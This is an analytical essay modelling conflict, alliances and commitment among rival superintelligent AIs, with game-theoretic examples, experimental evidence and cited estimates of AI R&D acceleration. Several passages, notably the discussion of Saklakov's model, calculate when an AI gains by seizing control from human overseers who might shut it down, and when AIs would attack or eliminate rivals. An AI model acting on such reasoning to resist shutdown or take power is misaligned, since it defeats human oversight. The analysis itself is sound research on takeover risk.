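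An agreement's stability depends less on the size of a lead than on how fast the lead could change. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, estimates in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the figure were nearer 1.3 or 3, and its estimate is 1.4 when it includes other developers' models. It guesses that AI's own contribution to the research accounts for about 80 per cent of the acceleration. The estimate compares Anthropic with its own past, so it does not show that Anthropic is pulling away from its rivals, who may be speeding up too.

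Large differences in how fast rivals gain strength are easier to imagine when the rivals are superintelligent AIs. Suppose two AIs start out equal, and then one doubles its strength every six months and the other every year. The faster one is twice as strong after a year and three times as strong after 19 months. If each AI's chance of winning equals its share of their combined strength, the faster one's chance reaches 0.75 at 19 months, and peace breaks down at that point if d = 0.2. If small differences in strength matter more, so that the odds of winning equal the square of the ratio of strengths, its chance reaches 0.75 in less than ten months.

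### The Lag-Attack-Defense model

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein derive their condition for a single winner, attack time < lag + defence time, from their Lag-Attack-Defense model. In this model, an attack permanently disables any AI that has not completed a defence, and a completed defence always works. Each AI first goes through a "takeoff", which ends when it is acting on its own and can plan an attack or a defence. The first AI can strike after its takeoff time plus its attack time. The second is safe after the lag plus its own takeoff time and defence time. Takeoff time is the same for both, so it cancels out.

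The second AI starts late, so it can lose even if defences are quicker to prepare than attacks. If it were 93 days behind, any attack that took less time than that to prepare would succeed, however quick the defence.

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein estimate the probability of a single winner in two ways. One is to ask which of the three times is likely to be the longest. In their example, the lag probably lasts months and the other two times last days. They give a probability of 0.90 that the lag is the longest and 0.02 that defence is. The first AI wins in both cases, so the probability of a single winner is at least 0.92. The remaining 0.08 is the probability that attack takes the longest, in which case the outcome depends on whether it takes longer than the other two combined.

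The other way is to treat each time as normally distributed. In the paper's first example using this method, the lag, attack time and defence time average 15, 30 and 3, with standard deviations of 3, 3 and 1, and the first AI's probability of winning is about 0.003. The first AI wins only if lag plus defence exceeds attack. On average it falls short by 12, which is 2.75 times the standard deviation of the difference (√19, or about 4.4). In the paper's other example, where the probability is about 1, lag plus defence exceeds attack by 57 on average.

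These are illustrations and not forecasts, and the two extremes show how much depends on the inputs.

The first AI's motive in this model is also preventive. It is sure to win until the second AI's defence is ready, so with d = 0.2 it can lock in 0.8 of the flow by attacking. If the two would be evenly matched once that defence is ready, the second AI could secure 0.4 by fighting, so it cannot credibly promise the first more than 0.6. The first AI therefore attacks before its advantage disappears, even though it is the stronger side.

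### What changes when the assumptions are relaxed

The simplest version of the model assumes that the first AI always attacks. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein then let it weigh the possible results. Suppose victory is worth 100 to it and peace 50. If a failed attack leaves it with 40, because it loses trade or suffers retaliation, attacking is the better choice whenever the chance of success is above one in six. If failure would destroy it, leaving it with 0, the chance must be above one half. With a 0.92 chance of success, it attacks in either case. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein conclude that we should almost always expect an attack unless failure carries a heavy penalty.

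In this model, letting either AI attack or defend changes little if both know which is ahead, because the second AI's attack succeeds only if its lag plus the time it needs to attack is less than the time the first AI needs to defend. But if neither knows which is ahead, both have more reason to defend, because an attack is less likely to work and an AI that attacks instead of defending may be disabled before it can strike.

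In theories of war that allow bargaining, by contrast, uncertainty about relative strength usually makes war more likely, because the sides cannot agree on what each could win. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein get the opposite result because the AIs they consider do not bargain. Secrecy about strength might therefore make conflict more likely between AIs that could make a deal, but less likely if no deal were possible.

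More rivals make a single winner less likely. Even if the rivals do not combine against an attacker, it has to divide its resources and win a separate race against each of them. If it had a 0.92 chance of defeating each of five rivals, and those chances were independent, its chance of defeating all five would be about 0.66.

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein argue that bargaining can be left out because the second AI has no reason to make concessions. Concessions would only strengthen the first AI, which would still gain by attacking later. This is convincing if the first AI's advantage lasts. But if the second AI will soon be safe from attack, its best hope may be to concede a lot now to gain time, as long as what it offers is worth more to the first AI than an immediate attack. They acknowledge that large gains from trade might persuade the first AI to keep a bargain.

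The model also assumes that all AIs need the same time for takeoff, attack and defence, and that luck doesn't affect the outcome. If the chance of success depended on relative strength, the pace of takeoff would matter after all, because the same lag in months could produce a much larger difference in strength in a faster takeoff.

### Offence and defence

The offence–defence balance is how hard it is to attack successfully compared with defending. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein tentatively think that attack will be quicker. They base this view on research into computer security, where attackers seem to have the advantage when both sides invest little.

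Suppose a system has ten flaws, and an attacker and a defender each search for them at random. The attacker wins if it finds any flaw the defender has missed. If each side finds one flaw, the attacker wins 90 per cent of the time. If each finds nine, the attacker still wins 90 per cent of the time, since it fails only if both have missed the same flaw. But if both find all ten, the attacker can't win. The attacker can therefore have the advantage until the defender has found almost all the flaws, and then lose it to the defender.

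Superintelligences might be able to search each other's software, or their own, thoroughly for flaws. If so, the most dangerous time would be before they had finished. An AI could also be attacked through the power stations, factories and cables it depends on, which it cannot patch like software. Distance could help the defender, especially between stars.

An attack can be easy without giving a large first-strike advantage. If each AI could destroy most of the other's hardware but not its means of retaliation, attacking would be easy but not worthwhile. Hidden copies and dispersed weapons reduce the first-strike advantage even if they do nothing to stop the initial attack.

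### Ways to keep the peace while power shifts

Two AIs could agree to limit how fast they improve. The faster one might accept, since in the first example it gets 50 from lasting equality and only 40 from the war its rise would provoke. The limits could still allow some inequality. If each AI's chance of winning equals its share of their combined strength and a fight would destroy 20 per cent of the flow (d = 0.2), one could become up to three times as strong as the other without provoking war. If a fight would destroy only 5 per cent, that limit falls to about 1.2 times.

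However, progress is hard to measure, even for an inspector with unusual access. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concludes only that it is "plausible" that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. Rival AIs would have the same reason to keep their methods secret.

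Hardware should be easier to count than ideas. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) accounts for growth in Anthropic's research hardware and attributes less than half of the acceleration to AI, compared with METR's 80 per cent. Tadepalli sees this as a reason to restrict research hardware. In one model he uses, software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × hardware^0.45, where labour includes AI work. With hardware fixed, doubling the rate of progress would take about 3.5 times as much labour. A limit on hardware would therefore slow an AI that was good at research but would not stop it.

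The rising AI could also compensate the other in advance. In the first example, B attacked because A had only one period to do this. Suppose A's chance instead rises steadily from 0.5 to 0.8 over seven periods. A can then give B the whole flow until the rise is complete, which makes waiting worth 40.35 to B, slightly more than the 40 it expects from attacking. Neither has to trust the other, because neither would gain by attacking partway through. This would not work if A's chance stayed at 0.5 for seven periods and then jumped, because B could take the flow and attack just before the jump.

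The more patient the AIs are, the harder it is for one to compensate the other in advance. At δ = 0.999, the same rise would have to take at least 65 periods for this to work. An AI that cared almost as much about the distant future as about the present might regard even a rise over several decades as sudden.

Sharing improvements would prevent the shift in power. If A gives B each discovery as it makes it, the odds stay even and each AI keeps 50. But A might hide a discovery until it is too late for B to respond. In the first example, a hidden improvement is worth at least 64 to A if it succeeds, and 40 if B finds out and attacks. A would do better by hiding it than by sharing it if the chance of success were above about 42 per cent. Sharing can also be risky, since a rival that understands an AI's design may find that AI easier to attack.

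Diminishing returns to self-improvement might keep AIs close in strength without any agreement. Suppose one AI has a three-month lead. If both double their strength every six months, the leader stays about 1.4 times as strong. If strength instead grows by a fixed amount each month, the leader's advantage shrinks to about 2.5 per cent after ten years. But if the first doubling takes six months and each later one takes half as long as the one before, the leader's strength grows without limit as it approaches the twelfth month, when the follower has doubled only twice. Physical limits would eventually stop such growth, but perhaps not before the leader had won.

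AI progress shows little sign of slowing so far. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), Mowshowitz reports that METR has observed no bottlenecks or strongly diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Cotra calculates that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Both describe current research, and progress could still slow once AI is well beyond human level.

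Even then, a slowdown would also shift power as the follower caught up. A leader that expected its chance of winning to fall back from 0.8 to 0.5 would lose 0.3, more than the limit of 0.25 at d = 0.2, so it would have the same motive to attack early that B had in the first example. At δ = 0.99, the follower could prevent an attack by giving up the whole flow while it caught up, but only if catching up took at least 11 periods.

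## How the threat of other superintelligences holds an alliance together

A superintelligence that could defeat any one of its rivals may still be too weak to defeat them all together. The threat it poses also gives those rivals a reason not to fight each other. The United States and the Soviet Union had such a reason until Germany's defeat in 1945. It is harder to explain what would keep allies together once the shared threat is gone.

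### Combining against a leader

Suppose one AI has a strength of 4, three others have 3 each, and the stronger side always wins. The leader can beat any one of the others, but the three together have 9 and can beat the leader. This is essentially why Millidge expects a lasting plurality of AIs.

The three weaker AIs have to combine early. If the leader defeats one of them and takes over its resources, its strength rises from 4 to 7, which is more than the other two's combined 6. Their time is also limited if the leader grows faster than they do. If it doubles its strength every six months and they double theirs every year, it will be stronger than all three together after about 14 months.

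Coalitions against the strongest AI are hard to form. The second- to tenth-strongest countries could probably overpower the strongest if they acted together, but they seldom try. A coalition of AIs would also have to keep its discoveries from the leader, and a single leak from any member would give them away, while the leader has only its own secrets to guard. The more likely result may be two or three blocs of similar strength, with the leader heading one of them.

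But a leader that keeps its technology to itself earns nothing from selling it, so it has less to spend on hardware and on other AIs' inventions. Eventually it should fall behind rivals that trade with one another. Whether that happens in time depends on how long the leader can fund itself from its reserves, and it may not need large reserves to sustain a lead of a few months.

Coalitions also suffer from free-riding, since each member prefers the others to do the fighting. *Brothers in arms* (Ke, Konrad and Morath, 2013) studies this in a game in which two allies compete with a single opponent for a prize of value V. Each player's effort is deducted from its payoff, and each side's chance of winning is its share of the total effort. If victory is worth v to each ally, the allies' chance of winning in equilibrium is v/(v + V).

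With an agreed even split, v is V/2 and the allies win one time in three. If they will have to fight each other for the prize afterwards, each can expect to spend a quarter of the prize's value on that second fight, so v falls to V/4 and they win one time in five. In both cases, the two allies are less likely to win than one opponent of the same ability, because each ally bears the full burden of its own effort but gets only part of the benefit.

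People have behaved roughly like this in at least one version of the experiment. According to the Max Planck Society's *Once the conflict is over, solidarity in alliances goes out of the window* (2012), the two allies together made only half as much effort as their opponent even with an agreed split of the prize, and less when they expected to fight over it. But in Ke and colleagues' 2010 working-paper version, which had 240 subjects, the allies roughly matched their opponent's effort, and expecting to fight later made no significant difference.

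Free-riding should be a smaller problem if defeat means destruction, because an AI that would lose everything has more at stake than a share of the spoils. If v rises to V, the formula gives the allies an even chance. A more awkward problem is that the AI whose help the others most need may have the least reason to join. In an experiment where players could choose whether to form an alliance, Herbst, Konrad and Morath (2015) found that weakly motivated players had an incentive to join and free-ride on the others, so strongly motivated players preferred to stand alone. However, they also found some evidence that people try harder in an alliance they have chosen.

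### Why three can be stable when two are not

A coalition that defeats the leader may then break up. *Coalition Formation in Non-Democracies* (Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin, 2008) analyses this problem for groups such as juntas, whose members cannot make binding promises to each other. In the model, each member has a fixed amount of power, and any subgroup with more than half of the group's power can expel the rest. The expelled members get nothing, and those who remain divide the resources in proportion to their power.

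A coalition is self-enforcing if no smaller group within it is both self-enforcing and able to expel the rest. The smaller group must be self-enforcing too because a member will not help expel others if it would be expelled next.

In an alliance of three AIs with powers of 3, 4 and 5, any two hold more than half of the total of 12 and can expel the third. But if the AIs with 4 and 5 expelled the AI with 3, the AI with 5 would hold more than half of the remaining 9 and could expel the AI with 4. The AI with 4 foresees this and refuses to take part. The AI with 3 refuses to join either of the others for the same reason. All three therefore stay in the alliance, although none of them trusts the others and no outside enemy threatens them.

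If a fourth AI with a power of 10 joins, the total rises to 22 and expelling a member takes more than 11. The newcomer can't expel anyone alone, and none of the others will partner with it, because in a group with one or two of them it would hold more than half of the power and could expel them next. The original three have 12 between them, which is enough to expel the newcomer, and they remain stable afterwards, so they expel it even if it has never threatened anyone.

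This balancing coalition passes the lost-enemy test because the three AIs were stable before the fourth arrived and are stable again once it has gone. Two AIs that had allied against the same enemy would not have this protection from each other.

Weakness can be an advantage in this model. When several self-enforcing groups could win, the one with the least total power forms, because each of its members then gets a larger share. If the fourth AI had permanently reduced its power from 10 to 3.5 before the others acted, it would have joined the AIs with 3 and 4 in expelling the AI with 5. An AI that fears a coalition might therefore gain by destroying some of its own weapons, provided the others could be sure it couldn't rebuild them quickly.

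Ke, Konrad and Morath (2013), in *Alliances in the Shadow of Conflict*, mention the two Roman triumvirates as alliances whose members turned on each other soon after reaching power. The first fits the theory well. Crassus died in battle in 53 BC, leaving only Caesar and Pompey, and by 49 BC they were at war. The second fits less well, because Antony did nothing to stop Octavian from pushing Lepidus aside in 36 BC, even though he would have been safer with a third man in place. Octavian defeated Antony five years later.

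### Which larger groups are stable

The same reasoning extends to any number of AIs. Suppose they are nearly equal in power but never exactly equal, and that expulsion still requires a majority. A group is then stable exactly when it contains no smaller stable group with a majority.

| Number of AIs | Largest stable group inside it | Does that group have a majority? | Stable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | yes, the stronger AI | no |
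| 3 | 1 | no | yes |
| 4 to 6 | 3 | yes | no |
| 7 | 3 | no | yes |
| 8 to 14 | 7 | yes | no |
| 15 | 7 | no | yes |

In a group of six, the strongest three have slightly more than half of the power, which is enough to expel the other three. In a group of seven, no three have a majority. Four, five or six members would have a majority, but none of those groups would be stable afterwards, so nobody can safely start an expulsion. Each stable size is twice the previous one plus one, which gives 1, 3, 7, 15, 31 and so on. A pair is stable only if the two AIs are exactly equal, and any small improvement by either would end that equality.

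Alliances of the larger sizes hold together only if their members are very evenly matched in strength. If the strongest three of seven AIs are each more than a third stronger than each of the other four, the three have a majority of the total strength and can expel the rest. Among fifteen AIs, the strongest seven can do the same if each is more than a seventh stronger than each of the other eight.

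The AIs would also have to agree on how strong each of them is, and follow the same chain of reasoning to its end. A group of seven holds together because any four that expelled the other three would soon fall apart, since any three of them could then expel the fourth. One AI that misjudged its own strength could start an expulsion that all the others knew was a mistake. Superintelligences should be good at the reasoning, but they may struggle to measure strength that a rival is trying to hide.

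A new superintelligence endangers such a group even if it is friendly. When a fourth AI of similar strength joins a stable group of three, the weakest three of the four can expel the strongest, so one of the original members may lose its place. The original three would therefore have good reason to prevent anyone from building another superintelligence.

### When expelling a member is harder

The pair is unstable because even a tiny advantage lets the stronger AI win. If attacking is harder than defending, the stronger AI might need a much larger advantage. For example, if expelling an AI requires more than 60 per cent of the group's power, two AIs with 55 and 45 per cent are safe from each other.

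But this makes a third AI less safe. In the earlier example of AIs with 3, 4 and 5, expulsion now requires more than 7.2 of the total of 12. The AIs with 4 and 5 have 9 together, so they can expel the AI with 3. The AI with 5 would then have 5 of the remaining 9, or about 56 per cent, which is too little to expel its partner. The AI with 4 can therefore join in without risking its own expulsion, and the AI with 3 loses the protection that its partners' distrust gave it.

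| Share of power needed to expel | What happens to the AIs with 3, 4 and 5 |
|---|---|
| more than 50% | all three stay, because no pair would last |
| more than 60% | 4 and 5 expel 3, and both remain |
| more than 80% | all three stay, because no pair is strong enough |

For nearly equal AIs, the stable group sizes under the 60 per cent rule are 1, 2, 4, 7 and 12. Better defences therefore do not steadily make everyone safer. When defenders have little or no advantage, three AIs can all survive because each is wary of the others. A moderate advantage can make two of them secure enough with each other to eliminate the third, and a large advantage protects all three. For the AIs with 3, 4 and 5 units of power, one of them is in danger when attackers need between about 56 and 75 per cent of the total power to win.

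### Uncertain victory, costly fights and binding promises

Acemoglu and colleagues assume that the stronger side always wins, but a fight between close equals may be more like a coin toss. Suppose three equal AIs each receive a third of the flow of resources. Any two of them are sure to beat the third if they attack together, and would then fight each other on even terms. If fighting destroyed nothing, each attacker could expect half of the flow on average, which is more than a third. The fear of being next no longer protects the victim, because neither attacker knows that it would lose the second fight.

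The destruction caused by fighting restores some of the protection. If each fight permanently destroys a fraction d of the flow, each attacker can expect (1 − d)²/2 after both fights, which is less than a third when d is above about 18 per cent. But once the third AI has gone, the two survivors would rather share what is left than destroy more of it, as two equal AIs usually would. Each then gets (1 − d)/2, so they gain from attacking the third AI unless d is above 33 per cent. The third AI is therefore in more danger when the other two are more likely to keep the peace with each other.

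The attack might also fail. With d = 0.1 and peaceful sharing afterwards, two AIs gain by attacking the third only if their chance of success is above 74 per cent. If their chance equals their share of the three AIs' combined strength, it is 67 per cent, and they don't gain at any level of damage. A third AI can therefore protect itself by making an attack less certain to succeed, for instance with hidden copies or dispersed weapons, even if it could never win.

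Binding promises similarly help the AIs that make them and endanger any that are left out. If the AIs with 3 and 4 could promise never to turn on each other, they would have 7 of the total of 12, enough to expel the AI with 5 under simple majority. Their shares would rise from 3/12 to 3/7 and from 4/12 to 4/7. Cooperation among all three is safe only if they can bind themselves together before any two do, and if they would rather do that than exclude one.

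### Buying off an attacker

These examples assume that power cannot change hands, but AIs could give up or seize hardware and energy. Niou and Ordeshook (1986), in *A Theory of the Balance of Power in International Systems*, model states whose resources are also their military strength. A coalition with more than half of all resources can defeat the others and divide what they had. The model assumes that fighting uses up no resources, that nobody can make binding agreements, and that each state wants above all to survive, and then to gain as many resources as possible.

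Suppose the AIs with 4 and 5 units threaten to take everything from the AI with 3. They could divide its 3 units so that each had 6, and then neither could defeat the other. Their partnership would be stable, so the victim cannot rely on their distrust of each other. But it can give one unit to the AI with 5, which leaves the three with 2, 4 and 6.

The strongest AI now has exactly half of the resources, which it got without a fight. The other two can hold it off together but cannot defeat it. It can gain more only if one of them helps it, and neither will, because with more than half it could defeat them both. The threatened AI has lost a third of its resources but survived.

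In this theory, a state survives if at least one winning coalition would need it. Among AIs with 4, 4, 4 and 1 units of resources, any two of the larger ones have a majority, so no winning coalition needs the smallest AI, and the others can absorb it. Being nearly as strong as the rest is therefore worth more than the resources themselves, because it makes an AI a useful partner that others have reason to keep.

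The leader in the earlier example could also save itself this way. Facing a coalition of 3, 4 and 5, the AI with 10 could give 6 units to the AI with 5, which would then have 11 of the 22 units. The former leader would keep 4, whereas under the rules of Acemoglu and colleagues it would have lost everything.

Under both theories, several self-interested powers can survive together without trust or an outside enemy, as long as none has more than half of the total. The theories differ on how safe this is. The bargain in Niou and Ordeshook's theory leaves the strongest AI with exactly half, so a one per cent error in measuring its strength, or a slightly faster rate of improvement, would put it over. When AIs are changing quickly, this balance seems less reliable than one in which the strongest AI has well below half.

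### How human allies behave after victory

In *Alliances in the Shadow of Conflict*, Ke and colleagues tested whether allies would share a prize or fight each other for it. The 282 subjects each played 24 rounds, in groups of two allies and one opponent, for a prize of 450 tokens per round. If the allies won, each chose whether to split the prize or compete for all of it. When only one chose to compete, a fight followed nine times out of ten.

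Some pairs could split the prize evenly. Others could only split it 70:30, and learned after winning who would get the smaller share. In two more versions with an even split, the allies first had to say whether they meant to share, privately to the experimenters in one version and in front of the other players in the second.

| Terms of the split | Allies who chose to fight | Victorious alliances that fought |
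|---|---|---|
| Even | 13.6% | 24.0% |
| 70:30 | 32.6% | 54.5% |
| Even, after a private statement | 16.8% | 27.5% |
| Even, after a public statement | 14.4% | 25.4% |

Players who cared only about money should not have fought. In theory, each side would spend 112.5 tokens on the fight and gain 112.5 on average, less than even the smaller share of 135 tokens. Former allies actually spent an average of 165 tokens each, which reduced their average gain to 60. Ke and colleagues suggest that people compare their share with their partner's and will give up money to avoid coming second.

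A superintelligence need not have that motive, but it might have a practical reason to act the same way. An AI that accepts 30 per cent may be too weak to resist when its partner demands more later. So unequal terms are risky between equals, even if both would be better off accepting them today. If one AI is stronger, the terms that keep the peace are probably unequal too, as in the bargaining examples.

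The allies' promises had almost no effect. In 89 per cent of the public statements, subjects said they intended to share, but about as many alliances fought as when nobody had said anything. Subjects were more honest in private, where those who said they would fight were 24 percentage points more likely to do so than those who said they would share.

The more effort a subject had put into the win compared with their partner, the more likely they were to choose to fight that partner afterwards, perhaps because they felt entitled to more or wanted to punish free-riding. The prospect of a quarrel also weakened the alliance beforehand. Subjects facing an even split put roughly 54 tokens into the joint fight, while those facing a 70:30 split put in about 17 fewer.

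The experiments in *Brothers in arms* made allies fight each other and measured how hard they fought. In the published version, Ke and colleagues report that former allies fought each other harder than strangers did. Their 2010 working paper had found no significant difference. In the second half of that experiment, fights between former allies used up 76 per cent of the prize, and fights between strangers used up 80 per cent. In the working paper's questionnaire, 38 per cent of former allies and 17 per cent of strangers said they had aimed to keep efforts low so that both players would earn more, which suggests some goodwill between former allies.

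Still, about three quarters of the alliances with an even split held after the enemy had gone, even though the computer kept changing the subjects' partners, so they had no continuing relationship to protect. That is better than the history of wartime alliances might suggest, but the stakes were a few euros and a fight could not destroy anyone. The 70:30 results are probably more useful for thinking about AIs, because they show that parties can fight even when a bargaining range exists.

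### Whether one aggressor forces conflict on everyone

Saklakov (2026), in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, conjectures that if any one of several AIs would lose nothing by seizing power, the only equilibrium involves some conflict, because its first move would force the others to react. If this is right, lasting peace would require that every AI be worse off for trying to seize power, even if most of them would rather share.

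This argument extends Saklakov's result about a single AI and human overseers who might shut it down, but Saklakov does not prove the extension. In one of his examples, the AI receives 1 unit per period, has a discount factor of 0.99 and faces a 1 per cent chance of shutdown each period. Staying under human control is worth about 50 to it. Seizing control is worth 99 minus whatever the AI loses in the takeover, so it gains by seizing control if it would lose less than about 49.

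The calculation would be the same for an AI that saw a 1 per cent chance each period of its allies expelling it. But in the model, a takeover always succeeds. If it succeeded only half the time and failure meant destruction, an attempt would be worth at most 49.5, slightly less than living with the risk. A coalition that can defeat an aggressor at least half the time can therefore remove the incentive for takeover on which the conjecture depends.

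The conjecture is close to being true by definition if the AI's expected gain accounts for how the others would respond, since an AI that still gains by attacking after everyone has responded will attack. If the expected gain leaves out that response, the conjecture is too strong, because many AIs might take over a world that did not resist but keep the peace if they expected resistance.

One aggressor also doesn't have to cause an endless general war. In the example with powers of 3, 4, 5 and 10, the three weaker AIs fight once, remove the strongest and then live in peace. The conjecture is most worrying when nobody can deter an AI, either because its goals give it no use for a peaceful share or because it expects to be destroyed anyway. The others could then only contain or remove it, and what happened next would depend on how many of them were left.

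### Present enemies, future entrants and unseen rivals

An enemy strong enough to beat either of two allies alone gives them a reason to stay together, but the reason disappears when they win. Allies who foresee this may choose to contain the enemy instead of destroying it, and their alliance could then last for a long time. The enemy would have to remain strong enough to be dangerous but too weak to break out, and that balance would be hard to keep while everyone is still improving. Similarly, the AI with 4 refuses to help remove the AI with 3 because the weaker AI's presence protects it from the AI with 5.

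A rival that does not exist yet could have a more lasting effect, since the allies cannot defeat it in advance. In the earlier example of armed peace, with δ = 0.99, attacking was worth 46 to each AI and peace was worth 45. Now suppose that in every period there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that a new AI will arrive, and that it could destroy a lone AI but not two together. Peace is still worth 45, but attacking is worth only 41.5, because the winner would have to face the newcomer alone.

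A much smaller risk would be enough. At δ = 0.99, the two AIs stay at peace if the chance of a new arrival is above about 1 in 4,900 per period. At δ = 0.999, the threshold is about 1 in 9,900. More patient AIs need less of an outside threat to stay allied, which is the opposite of the result for two AIs that face no such threat.

However, this assumes that a lone winner would always be weaker than two allies. The winner takes over the loser's resources, so once it has repaired the damage, it may be about as strong as the two were together. It could also spread out its hardware and build several different designs of itself, so that no single flaw would disable them all. A single AI with the combined strength of both could resist a newcomer as well as the alliance could.

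The threat of a new arrival deters attack much less if the winner is vulnerable only while it recovers. With a 1 in 1,000 chance of an arrival per period and a recovery of 20 periods, attacking at δ = 0.99 is worth 45.1, still slightly more than peace. A recovery of 40 periods lowers that to 44.4, and the peace holds. But at δ = 0.999, attacking is worth 477 even with a 40-period recovery, while peace is worth only 450. Very patient AIs would accept a brief period of weakness in return for permanent control, so the threat of a future entrant helps keep them cooperating only if being alone is a permanent handicap.

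The last possibility is an unseen rival that already exists, such as an AI built by a distant alien civilisation. Two AIs on Earth could not know when they would defeat it, so they would have no known last round from which their cooperation could unravel. An alien AI might also care how they had treated each other. If it wanted reliable partners, it might refuse to trade with an AI that had destroyed its only equal, or might attack that AI first.

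Suppose the meeting with the alien happens after 1,000 periods, the alien would not harm two AIs that had kept the peace, and the losses from arming and fighting are the same as before. The table shows the minimum share of its remaining future that a lone winner would have to expect to lose at the meeting for peace to be the better choice.

| Discount factor δ | Weight of a period 1,000 periods away | Expected loss needed to keep the peace |
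|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.00004 | no loss is large enough |
| 0.999 | 0.37 | 25% |
| 0.9999 | 0.90 | 11% |

For still more patient AIs, the figure approaches 10 per cent, the share of the flow that the two spend on arms. An expected loss that large is possible but hard to reach. If there were an even chance that the alien existed and an even chance that it would learn of the betrayal, the alien would have to take 40 per cent of what the winner had. The winner would also have a very long time to destroy the evidence.

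An unseen rival can thus keep two AIs at peace for longer than any enemy they could defeat, but only if the AIs are patient enough to care about a meeting far in the future and the rival remains a real possibility. Each region of space they searched and found empty would make a rival less likely, and the expansion of the universe would put the most distant rivals permanently out of reach. If the AIs could work out when their search would leave them too little to fear, they would know roughly when their alliance would end.

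## How superintelligences could prove their strength and bind their promises

In an example from Wei Dai, country A would win a war against country B nine times in ten, and the war would cost each of them $1 trillion. They could save the money by rolling a ten-sided die instead, with A taking over B on nine of the ten results. But, as in Powell's lottery, nothing holds the loser to the result. If A loses the roll, it can go to war anyway, so agreeing to the lottery raises B's chance of losing everything from 0.9 to 0.99. B could instead surrender in return for compensation, but A could take the compensation back once it had taken over.

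The only obstacle here is that A can't bind itself. In 2022, Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni listed this as one of four reasons why rational AIs might fight. The AIs might also have private information, such as how strong each of them is. They might miscoordinate, for example by holding out for different splits. Or one might prefer conflict because its goals include harming the other. Superintelligences may be far better than people at proving facts about themselves and at making promises they cannot break. That would help with private information and commitment, but it would do little about an AI that wants conflict, and it could make miscoordination worse.

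### How hidden strength causes fights

Private information can cause a fight even when binding deals are possible. Suppose A makes B a single offer, and B either accepts it or starts a fight that would destroy a tenth of the flow of resources. B has a 50% chance of winning if it is strong and a 20% chance if it is weak, but A doesn't know which it is. A strong B therefore expects 45% of the original flow from a fight, and a weak B expects 18%.

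If A offers 0.45, B accepts whether it is weak or strong, and A keeps 0.55. If A offers 0.18, a weak B accepts and A keeps 0.82, but a strong B fights and A can expect only 0.45. The low offer is better for A on average if A thinks the chance that B is weak is above 27 per cent. But if A makes that offer and B is strong, they fight and lose a tenth of the flow, which a split that reflected B's strength would have saved.

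To prevent this, B needs evidence of its strength that a weak AI could not produce, such as the result of an inspection. Announcing that it is strong isn't enough, because a weak B would gain by saying the same. Once AIs can offer such evidence, the strongest do so, and the others assume that any AI that stays silent is weaker. The strongest of the silent ones then gain by showing their strength, and so on down to the weakest. Economists call this process unravelling.

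Unravelling can hurt an AI that is unable to lie. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) describes an AI defending a castle that is equally likely to be strong or weak. An attacker would leave a strong castle alone and destroy a weak one, but would only raid the surrounding fields if it were unsure which it faced. An AI that could not lie would announce that its castle was strong whenever it was, so its silence would reveal a weak castle, and it would lose the castle half the time. An AI that could lie would not be believed, so it would suffer a small raid every time, which might be better on average.

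Evidence of strength can also reveal weaknesses. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) adapts a model of two countries on the verge of war. One has a weak point in one of two places. Its opponent will not risk guessing which, because it would lose more from a wrong guess than it would gain from a right one. But inspectors measuring the country's army would also find the weak point, so a strong country may refuse an inspection that could have prevented the war.

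The same thing can happen to a strong B in the first example. B gets 0.45 whether it fights or proves its strength, since A has no reason to offer more. So even a small risk that the proof will expose a flaw is enough to make B refuse. A would gain 0.1 from the proof and could promise to share that gain and not exploit the flaw, but this would only help if B could rely on the promise.

### Programs that read each other

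The computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz showed in 2004 how two agents could rely on each other's promises without an outside enforcer. Each agent chooses a program to act for it, and each program can read the other's code before acting. Two programs form a program equilibrium if neither agent would do better by choosing a different one.

In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, with the same points as before, mutual cooperation gives each agent 3 and mutual defection gives each 1. Suppose both agents submit this program: "If the other program's code is identical to mine, cooperate. Otherwise, defect." The programs match, so both cooperate and each agent gets 3. If A submits anything else, B's program defects and A gets at most 1. Cooperation is therefore an equilibrium of a single round. Because it needs no later rounds, this cooperation does not depend on the agents' patience, and a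 known last round cannot unravel it.

Tennenholtz's general result also applies to games other than the prisoner's dilemma. Any outcome that the players can reach by acting independently can be an equilibrium, provided each player gets at least as much as it could secure if the others did their worst to it. These outcomes include mutual defection, so readable programs make cooperation possible but do not guarantee it.

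Programs that compare code are also fragile. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) point out in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* that if two groups write slightly different versions of the same program, the two versions will defect against each other. Two AIs could avoid this by agreeing on an exact text in advance, but only if they were in contact.

*Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) studies a more flexible program called DupocBot, for "defect unless proof of cooperation". DupocBot searches all proofs up to a certain length. It cooperates if it finds a proof that the other program will cooperate with it, and otherwise it defects. Nobody can exploit it, as long as its system of logic proves only true statements.

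Two copies of DupocBot would cooperate with each other, though this is less obvious, since each cooperates only if it can first prove that the other will. They cooperate because of a result in logic called Löb's theorem. If a formal system can prove that a statement would be true if the system could prove it, then the system can prove the statement itself.

Here the statement is "both programs cooperate". If a short enough proof of it existed, each copy would find the proof and cooperate, which would make the statement true. The proof system can derive this conditional from the code. By Löb's theorem, it can then prove the statement itself, and if the limit on proof length is high enough, both copies find the proof and cooperate.

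CupodBot cooperates unless it can prove that the other will defect. By the same reasoning, two copies of it defect against each other, even though CupodBot seems more trusting. Duclaux and colleagues also settled an open problem by proving that DupocBot exploits CupodBot, and they checked all of these results in the proof checker Lean.

| Program A | Program B | What happens | Points for A, B |
|---|---|---|---|
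| DupocBot | always cooperates | both cooperate | 3, 3 |
| DupocBot | always defects | both defect | 1, 1 |
| DupocBot | DupocBot | both cooperate | 3, 3 |
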